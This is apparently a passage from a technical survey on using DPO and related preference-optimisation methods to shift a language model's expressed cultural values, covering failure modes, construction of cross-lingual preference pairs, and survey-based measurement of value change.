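The loss depends only on the probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers and has no term for values. The model can therefore lower it through any feature that tends to separate the two. If the chosen answers put duty first but are also shorter, the model can learn to put duty first, to write less, or both.

*Selective Tie Learning* (2026) explains this with a simplified model in which an answer's probability depends on a weighted sum of its features. Some are core features, which the preference depends on, and others are spurious features, which only correlate with the preference in the training data. Both kinds contribute to the difference between the two answers, and DPO cannot distinguish them.

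A spurious feature can gain influence in two ways, according to an analysis by Moya and colleagues that *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) summarises. The simpler way is through an average difference between chosen and rejected answers, which the model starts to learn from the first step. Suppose the chosen answer is shorter in every pair, but puts duty first more clearly in only 80% of pairs, with no difference in the rest. If both differences count equally on their respective scales, the initial push toward brevity is 1.25 times as strong as the push toward duty.

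Balancing the lengths, so that the chosen answer is longer as often as it is shorter, removes this initial push. The model can still learn a length preference if length correlates with how clearly the two answers differ in values. Suppose the chosen answer is usually longer in the pairs with the clearest difference. The model learns to rank these pairs correctly first, and their influence on training fades. In the remaining pairs the chosen answer is mostly shorter, so the model begins to prefer shorter answers.

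An experiment in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) suggests that the problem also occurs in practice. It compared two sets of pairs with the same prompts and the same underlying difference in quality. In one set, one model wrote all the chosen answers and another wrote all the rejected ones, while the other set drew on a larger pool of models. Reward accuracy, which measures how often the trained model ranks a pair correctly, differed by about 27% between the two sets. This is probably because the model can learn to recognise who wrote an answer when there are only two writers. Pairs made from a model's English and Chinese answers carry a similar risk.

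A falling loss therefore shows that the model has learned to distinguish the two sets of answers, but not whether it does so by their values. Testing that requires answers that differ only in the values they express.

### When one answer always wins

In the Bradley–Terry model, a probability of exactly 1 requires an infinite lead in reward. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) point out in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* that DPO's ideal gap is therefore infinite when one answer is always preferred to another in the data. The ideal model then never gives the rejected answer, however large β is. The same follows from the loss, −log σ(β × gap), which keeps falling as the gap grows and never reaches zero.

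Most datasets contain only one comparison for each prompt, so they can't show disagreement about which answer is better. Even if 80% of people would prefer answer A, a single comparison records a win for only one answer. With three comparisons, there is still a 51% chance that all three favour A. A steering dataset that always marks the answer with the target values as chosen contains no disagreement at all.

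Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues demonstrated the effect with three possible answers and no language model. Their data had one comparison per pair, in which A beat B, A beat C, and B beat C. They trained for 18,000 steps and repeated the experiment ten times. At every penalty strength they tried, DPO moved to always giving A. In another dataset, where C had no recorded comparisons, the probability of C also moved away from the reference model's, and the penalty did not control this change.

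The older procedure is less prone to this problem because its reward model usually fails to fit the data perfectly and so assigns finite rewards. DPO lacks this accidental protection. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (2024) likewise concludes that β does not effectively limit drift from the reference model, since the rewards implied by DPO can become infinite.

β affects a real run because it determines how soon the pushes weaken, as the table shows, and training lasts for a limited number of steps. But β alone does not determine how far the model finally moves. That also depends on the learning rate and when the developer ends training, so a paper that reports only β leaves out much of what determined the result.

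Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues proposed a different loss, IPO, which gives the gap a finite target of 1/(2β). This is 5 when β = 0.1 and 50 when β = 0.01. IPO penalises the squared distance from the target, so the loss rises again if the gap goes past it. In their small examples, IPO stayed near the reference model when the penalty was strong. However, Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, found that DPO beat IPO on AlpacaEval 2, a test of chat quality, with both versions of Mistral-7B they trained.

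### How a modest majority becomes near-unanimity

Now suppose that the data do record disagreement, with 60% of people preferring answer A and 40% preferring B. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the difference in reward is log(0.6/0.4) = log 1.5. The ideal model multiplies the reference odds by exp(difference/β), which gives

new odds of A = old odds of A × 1.5^(1/β)

With β = 0.1, the multiplier is 1.5^10, or about 58, so a model that started at even odds between A and B would give A about 98% of the time. With β = 0.01, the multiplier is about 4 × 10^17, and the model would almost never give B. Starting from even odds, the model would match the 60% of the population that prefers A only with β = 1, which is far above the usual settings.

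Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, derive this result for both DPO and the older procedure. They put the usual range of β at 0.01 to 0.1, and calculate that an 80% majority at β = 0.1 becomes a probability of 99.9999%. In the survey, 82% of Chinese respondents agreed with putting work first. If comparisons between a work-first and a leisure-first answer split 82 to 18, the ideal odds of the work-first answer would grow nearly four-million-fold at the same β. So adding a minority's answers to the dataset does not solve the problem of leaving that minority out.

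The reference model's leaning also matters. If it gives A only 1% of the time, multiplying the odds by 58 raises A to about 37%, and the trained model would still usually give the answer that most people reject. In *KTO*, Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) proved the general condition under which the ideal DPO model favours the minority's answer. Even at β = 1, the trained model's answers would match the population's preferences only if the reference model were neutral. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) describes the extreme case, in which the reference model leans almost entirely one way and the trained model discards the other opinion.

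These formulas describe an ideal solution that a short training run may never reach. In *No Preference Left Behind* (2024), two small models, GPT-2 Large and Pythia-2.8B, moved in the predicted direction. DPO training on conflicting opinions increased their margins in favour of the answers that the majority preferred. On test pairs where the chosen answer came from the minority, the margins were negative and became more negative as training continued.

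Exaggerating a majority can be useful. If raters disagree about a sum because a few of them made a mistake, following the majority removes the error. Slocum and colleagues note that raters disagreed 37% of the time in the dataset they used, and that much of this is probably noise. But when people disagree over whether to put work before family, the minority has not made a mistake.

One proposed remedy divides the KL penalty into two parts. One controls the variety of the model's answers, and the other controls how close the model stays to the reference model. In theory, this can make the model's answers match the split in the population. In experiments, a compromise between variety and quality worked best, because answer quality dropped when variety was pushed too far.

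### Why the chosen answer can become less probable

Training on preference pairs often makes the chosen answers less probable. This can happen because the loss depends only on the gap between the changes in the two answers' log-probabilities, and many different changes produce the same gap. If the log-probability of the chosen answer rises by 5 and that of the rejected answer falls by 5, the gap is 10. The gap is also 10 if the chosen answer falls by 5 and the rejected answer falls by 15, which makes the chosen answer about 148 times less probable than before. With β = 0.1, the loss is 0.313 in both cases.

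Direct preference optimisation can lower the probability of the chosen answer as well as the rejected one. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this fall in the chosen answer's probability *likelihood displacement*. Because the probabilities of all answers add up to 1, whatever the chosen and rejected answers lose must go to other answers. The displacement is benign if those other answers mean the same as the chosen one, and catastrophic if they mean the opposite.

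Razin and colleagues produced catastrophic cases with a single training prompt. They gave the model a statement, asked it to reply in one word whether it agreed, and trained it to prefer one chosen word to one rejected word. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 at its lowest, averaged over ten runs, and "Yes" became more probable. Training Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No" reduced the probability of "Yes" from 0.99 to 0.03, but the words that became more probable were harmless variants, such as "yes" without a capital letter.

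A model stores each token as a list of numbers, which can be pictured as an arrow. Tokens with related meanings tend to have arrows that point in similar directions. Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves it along the difference between their two arrows. Their shared negative meaning largely cancels out, and what remains may point toward "Yes".

For longer answers, the model's internal states at each token also matter. Razin and colleagues used these states to give each pair a similarity score, which measures how much the summed states of the two answers point the same way, then subtracts the squared length of the chosen answer's sum. They trained models on groups of 512 pairs, with scores varying from group to group. The chosen answers lost more probability in groups with higher scores and gained probability in groups with low scores. The number of edits needed to turn one answer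 into the other did not predict these changes.

The effect can make training do the opposite of what was intended. Razin and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, using pairs of the model's own answers. In more than 70% of cases both answers were refusals, so the training mostly taught the model to prefer one refusal to another. Its refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest similarity scores prevented this fall. Adding a loss term that directly raised the probability of the chosen answers also prevented it, but increased refusals less than filtering the pairs did.

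*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) describes a "squeezing effect", in which lowering an answer's probability during training moves much of that probability to whatever output was already most likely. The effect is stronger if the lowered answer was already improbable. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) adds that the size of the gap between the chosen and rejected answers can therefore be misleading, since it may keep growing while both answers and unrelated alternatives lose probability.

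This is a risk when training on values, because a model that usually recommends delegating can word that advice in many ways. If training lowers the probability of one wording that is already rare, that probability could move to the model's most likely wording of the same advice. The loss would fall while the expressed value stayed the same or became stronger. Pairs in which both answers recommend delegating, one slightly more reluctantly than the other, seem especially risky because they resemble the pairs of refusals.

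The chosen answer can gain probability during training, as Razin and colleagues observed with dissimilar pairs. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) reviews an argument by some researchers that it must always lose probability. Because the KL divergence is never negative, the average log-probability of answers sampled from the reference model cannot rise as the model changes. But this average covers both chosen and rejected answers, so the chosen ones can still gain if the rejected ones lose enough.

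A fall in the probability of the preferred training answers is not always a problem. Any particular answer of 100 words is very improbable, and nobody needs the model to reproduce it exactly. Steering succeeds if the group of answers that express the target values becomes more probable, even if the training examples do not. *DPO-Shift* (2025) shows that displacement also affects prompts outside the training data, so the loss and the gap are not enough to check for success. That requires generating new answers from the trained model and examining what they recommend.

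### KTO and SimPO

Many variants of DPO change one part of the loss. KTO, which Ethayarajh and colleagues named after the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, removes the need for pairs. Each example is a single answer with a label that says whether it is desirable. For a desirable answer, the basic loss is

1 − σ(β [log π(answer)/πref(answer) − z])

where z is an estimate of how far the model as a whole has moved from the reference model. For an undesirable answer, the two terms in the bracket change places. A desirable answer therefore has to gain more than the model's general drift would explain. Someone steering a model could label answers with the target values desirable and answers with the source values undesirable, without finding two answers to the same question.

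KTO also differs from DPO in how it treats difficult examples. In DPO, a pair that the model ranks very wrongly keeps its full influence, because the factor σ(−β × gap) approaches 1. KTO reduces the influence of examples the model gets very wrong, as well as those it has already learned. Ethayarajh and colleagues see this as protection against wrong labels, but acknowledge that the model may also ignore examples that are hard but necessary. This could be a problem if the target values are very different from the model's own.

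In tests on models with 1 to 30 billion parameters, KTO matched or exceeded DPO. One 7-billion-parameter model scored 53.5 on a set of school mathematics problems when trained with KTO, compared with 40.0 when trained with DPO. These tests covered general ability and the quality of answers, so they don't establish which method is better at changing a model's expressed values.

SimPO keeps the pairs but removes the reference model. It scores an answer by its average log-probability per token:

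loss = −log σ(β × average for chosen − β × average for rejected − γ)

The extra setting in SimPO, γ (gamma), is the margin by which the chosen answer should beat the rejected one. Meng and colleagues designed SimPO to address a mismatch between how DPO trains a model and how the model generates text. DPO's training objective depends on how much the chosen answer has gained on the rejected one since the start of training, but the model writes text according to its current probabilities. The chosen answer can therefore gain a lot and still be less probable than the rejected one. After DPO training, the chosen answer had the higher average log-probability per token in only about half of the training pairs.

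Averaging also reduces the influence of length, because a long answer no longer scores lower just for containing more tokens. Meng and colleagues recommend a β between 2.0 and 2.5 for SimPO. These values can't be compared directly with a β of 0.1 in DPO, because SimPO's β multiplies a different quantity and SimPO has no reference model to keep the trained model close to. SimPO beat DPO by up to 6.4 points on one test of chat quality and up to 7.5 on another.

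SimPO has no reference model, so nothing in its loss keeps the rest of the model's behaviour in place. Meng and colleagues found that their models still stayed close to the starting point. They attribute this to a small learning rate, the robustness of large models and preference data that covered many subjects and tasks. A dataset of only value-eliciting questions would lack that variety, so there is less reason to expect SimPO training on it to leave a model's arithmetic or coding unchanged.

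## Building preference pairs from model-generated answers

DPO can learn anything that separates the chosen answers from the rejected ones, so the result of steering depends heavily on the pairs. For a shift from English to Chinese answers, a developer can build them in seven steps:

1. Choose value-eliciting questions.
2. Translate the questions into Chinese.
3. Collect answers to the English questions in English and to the Chinese questions in Chinese.
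4. Translate the Chinese answers into English, the language in which the model's values should change.
5. Mark the translated Chinese answer as chosen and the English answer as rejected.
6. Filter out faulty pairs and pairs that do not differ in values.
7. Set some questions aside for testing.

Cahyawijaya and colleagues carried out the first four steps on a large scale. They were training UniVaR, a text-embedding model that places question-and-answer pairs by the values they express, but the same procedure can supply preference pairs. GPT-4 wrote 50 scenarios for each of the 87 values on their list, and a second model, Mixtral 8x7B, turned the scenarios into questions. The researchers removed irrelevant questions by hand, which left 4,296. Mixtral then paraphrased each question four times, bringing the total to 21,480. The researchers translated these into 25 languages, collected answers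 from language models in the languages each model supported, and translated the answers into English. This produced about a million question-and-answer pairs.

The paraphrases reduce the risk that an answer depends on one particular wording, but they complicate dividing the data into training and test sets. If a developer splits all 21,480 versions at random and trains on 80% of them, 99.8% of the test questions will have at least one paraphrase in the training data. All versions of a question therefore need to be in the same set.

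A stricter test uses questions from a different source than the training data. *PLURAL* (2026) describes a model trained with DPO on synthetic preference pairs and tested with GLOBE, a cultural framework not used in training. GLOBE compares countries on nine dimensions, and the model wrote open-ended answers to 100 prompts for each. A model that had only memorised the wording of its training answers should do badly on this test.

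### The overtime question as a preference pair

For the question about overtime, the prompt is in English. The chosen answer is ChatGLM's Chinese answer translated into English, which begins "I would rather work overtime to complete the task". The rejected answer is LLaMA-2's, which is to delegate.

The pair is meant to teach the model to put duty above free time, but the two answers also differ in other ways. The chosen answer has 16 words and the rejected one has 10. Only the rejected answer contains a grammatical error ("I would rather delegating tasks"). A Chinese model wrote one answer and an American model wrote the other, and only the chosen answer went through a translation program.

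Translation can also reverse the meaning of an answer. Cahyawijaya and colleagues illustrate their procedure with a third answer, from the Arabic model Jais, which also chooses overtime. Two of the three original answers therefore choose overtime, but only one of the English versions does, and the other two choose delegating. Either the translation program reversed one of the overtime answers, or the illustration contains a mistake. If the program reversed the Chinese answer, both answers in the pair would recommend delegating.

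NLLB-200, the translation program they used, is relatively weak in Chinese. On a 0-to-100 measure of overlap with human translations, its translations into English scored 56 from Chinese, 66 from Hindi and Arabic, and 68 from French. Someone who reads both Chinese and English should therefore check a sample of the pairs before training.

### The language of the prompt

If the chosen answers are in Chinese and the rejected ones in English, the easiest difference for the model to learn is the language itself. Translating the chosen answers into English removes that difference, but it adds a step and can introduce errors.

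Lee, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Lingual Optimization for Language Transfer in Large Language Models*, use this effect on purpose to make models trained mostly on English reply in the user's language. They translated 6,400 English questions and answers into each of six other languages. For a question in Swahili, the chosen answer was in Swahili and the rejected one in English, and for a question in English this was reversed. Both answers had the same content, so the pairs mainly taught the model which language to use. The method also included some SFT on the translated answers. With GPT-4o as the judge, the resulting Llama-3-8B model won 83% of comparisons in Swahili against one trained with SFT alone. Because pairs like these teach language choice, pairs meant to change values should have both answers in the same language.

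In *CROCO*, Zhang, Basirat and Elliott (2026) tested how the language of the prompt affects DPO. Two multilingual models each wrote 64 answers per prompt for 20,000 prompts in seven European languages, and a reward model scored the answers. The highest-scoring answer to each prompt became the chosen answer. The rejected answer was the one closest to two standard deviations below the average score, so it was clearly worse but usually still attempted the task.

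When the researchers combined the seven languages into one dataset, the two answers in a pair could be in different languages. They compared three versions of this dataset, with the prompt in the language of the chosen answer, in a random language, or in the language of the rejected answer. The table gives the change in the average test score of one of the models, EuroLLM-9B.

| Test language | Prompt matches chosen answer | Random prompt language | Prompt matches rejected answer |
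|---|---|---|---|
| Danish | +1.1 | −0.2 | −1.4 |
| German | +1.2 | −0.6 | −1.1 |
| English | +0.3 | −1.5 | −1.4 |
| Spanish | +0.9 | −0.6 | −2.0 |
| French | +0.8 | −2.5 | −4.7 |
| Italian | −1.3 | +3.6 | +7.3 |
| Dutch | 0.0 | −2.6 | −2.8 |

Matching the prompt to the chosen answer worked best in every language except Italian. The researchers attribute the Italian result to the small number of Italian tests and the large variation in their scores. The tests covered skills such as reading comprehension, general knowledge and common sense, but not values. All the languages use the Latin alphabet, so the result is only indirect evidence about English and Chinese.

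This finding complicates steering, which aims to change the model's answers to English questions by using answers to Chinese questions as targets. Using Chinese prompts with Chinese chosen answers would follow the rule, but the model may already express the target values when asked in Chinese, and the training might not change its English answers. Using English prompts with Chinese answers would break the rule and encourage the model to reply in Chinese.

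Translating the chosen answer into English puts the prompt and both answers in the same language. But the translated answer is still a reply to a Chinese question, and the model may be very unlikely to write anything like it in English.

### The model's own answers and borrowed answers

The answers in preference pairs can come from the model being trained, which makes them on-policy, or from another model. Zhang, Basirat and Elliott compared the two by training EuroLLM-9B on its own answers and on answers from a smaller model, aya-3B. Training on its own answers improved its scores in 10 of 14 settings, by up to 3.6 points. With aya-3B's answers, the largest gain was 1.7 points, and many scores stayed flat or fell slightly.

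The researchers conclude that the origin of the answers matters more than their quality, but their experiment does not fully separate the two. Aya-3B has a third as many parameters as EuroLLM-9B and started with lower scores in all seven languages, so its answers were probably worse. The pattern also had exceptions. In Danish, when the researchers trained on all languages together, borrowed answers raised the score by 1.7 points and the model's own answers by 1.1.

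A model trained mostly on English may be unable to write usable Chinese, in which case the chosen answers have to come from another model. If the rejected answers also come from another model, they may be ones the model being trained was already unlikely to write, and the squeezing effect could then strengthen its usual advice. Taking the rejected answers from the model itself reduces this risk. But then one model writes all the rejected answers and another writes all the chosen ones, so the model being trained can learn to tell which model wrote an answer.

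There are two ways to get chosen answers from the model itself. The simpler one is to sample many English answers and keep those that express the target values. This works well if, for example, the model chooses overtime in 30% of its answers. If it does so in only 1%, 64 samples have a 47% chance of including at least one such answer.

The other way is to add an instruction and later delete it. *Dicta-LM 3.0* (2026) describes a Hebrew and English model that sometimes switched languages after reading a search result in the other language. The developers added an instruction to reply in the right language, sampled the model's reply, and removed the instruction from the preference pair. A developer could similarly ask a model to put duty above leisure, keep the answer, and delete the request.

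Instructing the model to emphasise a value such as duty should produce fluent English in the model's own style, without translation. But it also changes the target from the answers a model gives in Chinese to the answers it gives when asked to emphasise duty. If the instruction is to answer as a Chinese person would, the answer may reflect a stereotype.

### Separating values from other differences

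Translated text often keeps traces of the original language, known as translationese, and software can detect some of them. Cahyawijaya and colleagues used English translations of European Parliament speeches to test how well different text embeddings reveal the original language. In one version of the test, embeddings from the language model BERT identified it 27% of the time, compared with 17% for UniVaR, which they had trained to leave out such traces.

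The recipe above translates only the chosen answers, so DPO could teach a model to write translationese. Zhang, Basirat and Elliott argue that DPO is robust to translation noise because it learns from the difference between two answers, and noise in both largely cancels out. In their experiments, SFT on translated data lowered scores by up to 11.3 points, while DPO never lowered them by more than 1.3. But the DPO pairs contained no translated answers, only the models' own replies to translated prompts, so the comparison does not directly test this argument. Even if the argument is correct, it does not apply to the recipe above, where only the chosen answers contain translation noise.

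One control is to translate the rejected answer into Chinese and back into English, so that both answers have been machine-translated. The match is imperfect because the rejected answer is translated twice and the chosen answer only once. Another option is to have the same model rewrite both answers in plain English, although this could weaken the values they express.

A separate training run can measure how large an apparent shift in values translation alone produces. In this run, the chosen answers are English answers translated into Chinese and back, and the rejected answers are the untranslated originals. The two should express the same values, so any apparent shift must come from the translation.

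Length also depends partly on language. In the *CROCO* data, translations into French, Italian and Spanish were consistently longer than those into Danish, Dutch and German. Keeping only pairs whose answers have similar lengths is safer, since balancing lengths across the dataset is not enough.

A model that writes worse Chinese than English will tend to give vaguer or less coherent answers in Chinese. *Psychological Steering in LLMs* (2025) describes using fluency and coherence filters to monitor a model's text at different amounts of DPO training. A developer could use similar filters before training to remove pairs in which one answer reads much worse than the other.

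Refusals are harder to interpret. When Cahyawijaya and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether to get an experimental vaccine, it replied in English that it could not give personal medical advice. In Chinese, it recommended that anyone eligible get vaccinated as soon as possible. The researchers interpret this as a contrast between freedom of choice and social responsibility, but it could also mean that ChatGPT's safety training works better in English. If the Chinese answer is used as the chosen response, the pair could teach a model to recommend medical treatment.

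Evaluations have a similar problem, because an evaluator could mistake refusals or mid-scale answers for a cultural preference. According to *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (2026), a more detailed prompt raised a Llama model's refusal rate from 10% to 30%, and 40% of a Qwen model's answers stayed at 5 or 6 on a ten-point scale. The simplest control is to remove every pair that contains a refusal.

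Some answers also contain facts that apply only in certain places. When Cahyawijaya and colleagues asked whether someone who is allowed to smoke marijuana should do so, a Chinese answer from the model Aya described it as illegal and mentioned prison and the death penalty. An English answer from Jais listed health risks alongside benefits such as relaxation. The difference reflects law as well as values. Training on this pair could teach a model to tell users that marijuana is illegal even where it is legal.

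Using the same model to write both answers removes most differences in style that come from the model. If a developer needs two models, each can answer in both languages and supply half of the chosen answers and half of the rejected ones. Which model wrote an answer then doesn't predict whether it was chosen or rejected.

Zhang, Basirat and Elliott made a similar check for language. They found that each language appeared at similar rates among the chosen and the rejected answers, so the model could not learn simply to prefer English. Preference pairs that steer toward Chinese answers cannot pass this check because the chosen answer always comes from Chinese, so it is more important to remove traces of the language.

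As a final check, a developer can train a simple classifier to pick out the chosen answer using only features such as length, punctuation and the use of lists. If the classifier is right much more than half the time, DPO can learn from those features too.

### Checking that the answers differ in values

Even a pair without these problems is of little use if both answers express the same values, which could be common. In the moral scenarios that Farid and colleagues tested, about four in five pairs of English and Chinese answers would have contained the same verdict. Longer answers can still differ in their reasons, but training on an unfiltered dataset may mostly teach a model differences in style.

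The answers can also differ in unexpected ways. Cahyawijaya and colleagues asked models whether someone should give all their money to a noble cause, even if it meant becoming poor. SeaLLM, a model for Southeast Asian languages, answered in English that this was noble and that people sometimes need to give up personal interests for a wider benefit. ChatGLM's Chinese answer began with the need for a financial safety net.

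In this case, always choosing the Chinese answer would train a model to put personal security above sacrifice for others. A developer who wants more collectivist answers would therefore be wrong to assume that the Chinese answer always provides them, though the rule works if the goal is to match whatever models say in Chinese.

Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, tested how much the difference in values matters. They trained Llama 3 and Qwen3 models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, first with SFT and then on preference pairs. At intervals, they asked the models 550 questions on 11 topics, such as immigration and abortion, and sampled five answers to each. GPT-4o classified each answer as supporting the topic, opposing it or neutral.

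SFT changed these stances quickly. After SFT on real chatbot conversations, the probability that Llama-3-3B gave a neutral answer about immigration was 0.38 higher. The researchers then trained this model with DPO on UltraFeedback, a popular preference dataset. In the three topics they report in detail, no stance's probability changed by more than 0.13. DPO on HH-RLHF, another popular dataset, had similarly small effects.

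To find out why, the researchers looked for training pairs that resembled their test questions and measured the *value gap*, the difference in stance between the chosen and rejected answers. They described each answer by its probabilities of being supportive, neutral or opposed. The gap is 0 if these probabilities are the same for both answers, and about 1.41 if one answer is fully supportive and the other fully opposed. Most pairs in both datasets had a gap close to 0. Their answers often differed in style or tone, but rarely in stance.

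Bhatia and colleagues then built a dataset with a large value gap. They took 9,453 prompts on the same topics from the two datasets and instructed Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to answer each one twice, once supporting a position and once opposing it. One model wrote both answers in the same language, which avoids most of the problems with cross-language pairs. They then trained models in both directions, toward support and toward opposition. The table shows how much the probability of the chosen stance changed in Llama-3-3B.

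| Topic | DPO, support chosen | DPO, opposition chosen | SimPO, support chosen | SimPO, opposition chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | +0.84 | +0.90 | +0.43 | 0.00 |
| Immigration | +0.53 | +0.46 | +0.15 | +0.02 |
| Climate action | +0.44 | +0.57 | +0.24 | +0.02 |
| Death penalty | +0.30 | +0.81 | −0.01 | −0.01 |

DPO can change a model's stance substantially in either direction when there is a clear value gap, but it did not always work. The probability of answers supporting racism fell by 0.07 after the model was trained to prefer them.

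Bhatia and colleagues conclude that DPO strongly amplifies stances a model already leans toward and only partly shifts it toward others. Their immigration results fit this conclusion, but in the other three topics in the table, opposition increased more than support. A stance that is already common also has less room to grow, so the increases are hard to compare.

The comparison between methods is also uncertain. SimPO moved the model much less than DPO, and reinforcement learning with a reward model barely moved it on most topics. But DPO's learning rate was 20 times that of the other two, which could explain much of the difference.

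These pairs are also more extreme than most English and Chinese answers would be, because the instructions required the model to make its position clear in every response. A developer can check whether cross-language pairs have a similar gap in stance by having a language model judge both answers, then remove the pairs that agree and check a sample by hand. Other researchers ensure a gap by having people score the answers or by generating opposites of survey statements.

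### Changes in Olmo 3 during DPO

Ordinary preference data can sometimes change a model's values considerably. One group of researchers followed Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, an open model whose training data are public, through each stage of its training. They gave it 43,960 requests, each involving an implicit choice between two values, and ranked 265 values by how strongly the answers favoured them.

The ranking changed most during SFT on instructions and during DPO, and least during the final stage of reinforcement learning. SFT moved the model toward cautious values, such as age-appropriateness. DPO moved it back toward values such as goal orientation, and the model complied with risky requests more often.

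This does not necessarily contradict *Value Drifts*. Olmo's developers used different preference data, in which the preferred and rejected answers may have differed more on the values that changed. The two tests also measure different things, so a model that refuses fewer requests can rank goal orientation higher without changing its stance on immigration. Refusals were closely related to the value rankings of many models, and cautious values still tended to rise and fall together in a version of the test rewritten to avoid refusals.

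How much DPO changes a model's values depends on the starting model as well as on the value gap between the chosen and rejected answers. The researchers trained Olmo on 16,000 of its DPO pairs, once with the original labels and once with the chosen and rejected answers swapped. The gap was the same size in both runs, but the swapped labels changed the model's values more, and made it more cautious.

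In another run, the chosen answers were more cautious than the rejected ones, but the model became less cautious. The researchers attribute this to the chosen answers still being much less cautious than what the model would have written itself.

Borrowed answers could cause the same problem in cultural steering. Suppose a model already recommends overtime in most of its answers, and a developer wants it to do so more firmly. The chosen answers recommend a compromise between work and leisure, and the rejected ones recommend leisure. The chosen answer in every pair favours work more than the rejected one does, but training could still move the model from overtime toward compromise. The developer should therefore compare the chosen answers with the model's current answers, as well as with the rejected ones, before training.

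## Measuring whether a model's values have moved

Researchers have to compare a model's answers to new questions before and after training, because a falling loss does not show that its expressed values have changed. They use survey questions, forced choices between two actions, free answers scored by a judge, or distances between text embeddings of the answers. The results of all four methods also depend on things other than values, such as the order of the options or traces of translation, and training can change these effects too.

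### Survey questions

The main advantage of a survey question is that thousands of people have already answered it. Suppose a question asks how important work is in life, from 1 (very important) to 4 (not at all important). The table shows made-up answers from a target population and from a model that answers the question many times. The last two rows show models that would imitate the population poorly.

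| | Share choosing options 1 / 2 / 3 / 4 | Mean | Earth mover's distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target population | 50 / 30 / 15 / 5% | 1.75 | 0 |
| Model before training | 10 / 20 / 40 / 30% | 2.90 | 1.15 |
| Model after training | 40 / 35 / 20 / 5% | 1.90 | 0.15 |
| Always picks option 2 | 0 / 100 / 0 / 0% | 2.00 | 0.75 |
| Picks at random | 25 / 25 / 25 / 25% | 2.50 | 0.75 |

The earth mover's distance, or Wasserstein distance, is the least work needed to turn one distribution of answers across the four options into the other, where work is the share of answers moved multiplied by the number of scale points they move. For ordered options, it is the sum of the absolute differences between the two distributions' running totals. Before training, 10% of the model's answers are at option 1, 30% at option 2 or below, and 70% at option 3 or below. The population's totals are 50%, 80% and 95%.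 The differences are 0.40, 0.50 and 0.25, so the distance is 1.15 scale points. After training, the differences are 0.10, 0.05 and 0, so the distance is 0.15.

In this case the difference between the means gives the same two numbers, but it is misleading for a model that always picks option 2. That model's mean is only 0.25 points from the population's, while its earth mover's distance is 0.75 because it shows none of the disagreement among people. DPO could easily produce such a model, because it tends to turn a modest majority into near-unanimity.

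The earth mover's distance can mislead as well. A model that picks answers at random also scores 0.75, so if training damaged the model into answering randomly, it would appear to have moved a third of the way to the target. Because the population is divided, a model that always gives the same answer scores at least 0.75. Researchers who collect only one answer per question therefore cannot distinguish a model that reproduces the population's spread of opinion from one that always gives a typical answer.

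A large shift can also be in the wrong direction. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* reports separately how far a model's answers moved from its English ones and how much closer they came to people's answers. It uses 101 World Values Survey questions and measures distance on a scale from 0 to 1. Asking in the local language moved four models' answers by 0.11 to 0.14 on average. Three models' answers ended up slightly further from those of people who speak the language, and the fourth model's, Gemini 2.5 Flash's, came only 0.012 closer.

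Refusals complicate these comparisons. When the researchers asked the models to predict how a person from a given country would answer, Gemini's answers moved furthest toward the human ones, by 0.075 compared with 0.073 for GPT-5.4. But Gemini gave usable answers to only 79% of the questions, while GPT-5.4 did so for 97%. If training changes how often a model refuses, its scores before and after training cover different questions, so the comparison should include only questions it answered both times.

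The way a researcher collects the answers can matter as much as the model. In *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, Libovický (2026) gave 143 World Values Survey questions to four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Libovický varied whether the models gave only a number or explained their reasoning first, and whether they used greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token, or sampled tokens according to their probabilities. Libovický then rescaled all answers to between 0 and 1 and averaged the squared differences between each model's answers and a country's mean answers.

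On this measure, the United States and Britain are 0.009 apart, and Germany and Iran are 0.069 apart. Mistral 7B was 0.022 from the United States when it reasoned first and sampled its answers, about as close as Western countries are to each other. With greedy decoding, the same unchanged model was 0.188 away, more than two and a half times the distance between Germany and Iran.

Libovický recommends letting models reason first and sampling at least 100 answers per question, whereas most earlier studies sampled between 1 and 10. But reasoning first does not help every model. With sampling, it roughly doubled EuroLLM's distance from the United States, from 0.059 to 0.125. For measuring a shift, using the same settings before and after training probably matters more than which settings are used.

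Averages also don't show how opinions go together. For example, people who want religion to play a larger role in society may be more likely to say that mothers of young children should stay at home. Libovický calculated the correlation between every pair of questions, across respondents for people and across repeated runs for models, and measured how much these patterns differed. Countries differed from each other by 0.64 to 0.95, but the models differed from people by about 1.1 to 2.1. Mistral differed by 1.62 even from the country whose average answers it matched best, because its opinions were much more strongly correlated than people's are. A steered model could similarly match the Chinese average on every question while combining opinions in ways that few Chinese people do.

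Surveys can also mislead because models tend to agree with whatever statement they read. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) cites an evaluation by Meyer and colleagues of 56 models on 29 questionnaires. People who agree with a statement usually disagree with its opposite, so the correlation between their responses to opposite statements was between −0.69 and −0.82, while for models it was between +0.61 and +0.81. If DPO made a model more agreeable, a survey containing only statements that put work first would wrongly show a move toward duty. Adding statements that put leisure first would expose the error.

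Even a reliable survey answer may be a poor predictor of the advice a model gives. STONIC, another evaluation that Didenko and colleagues cite, compared models' answers to a questionnaire on Schwartz's values with how the same models completed descriptions of everyday situations. The two were almost unrelated, with a median rank correlation of 0.04.

### Forced choices between two actions

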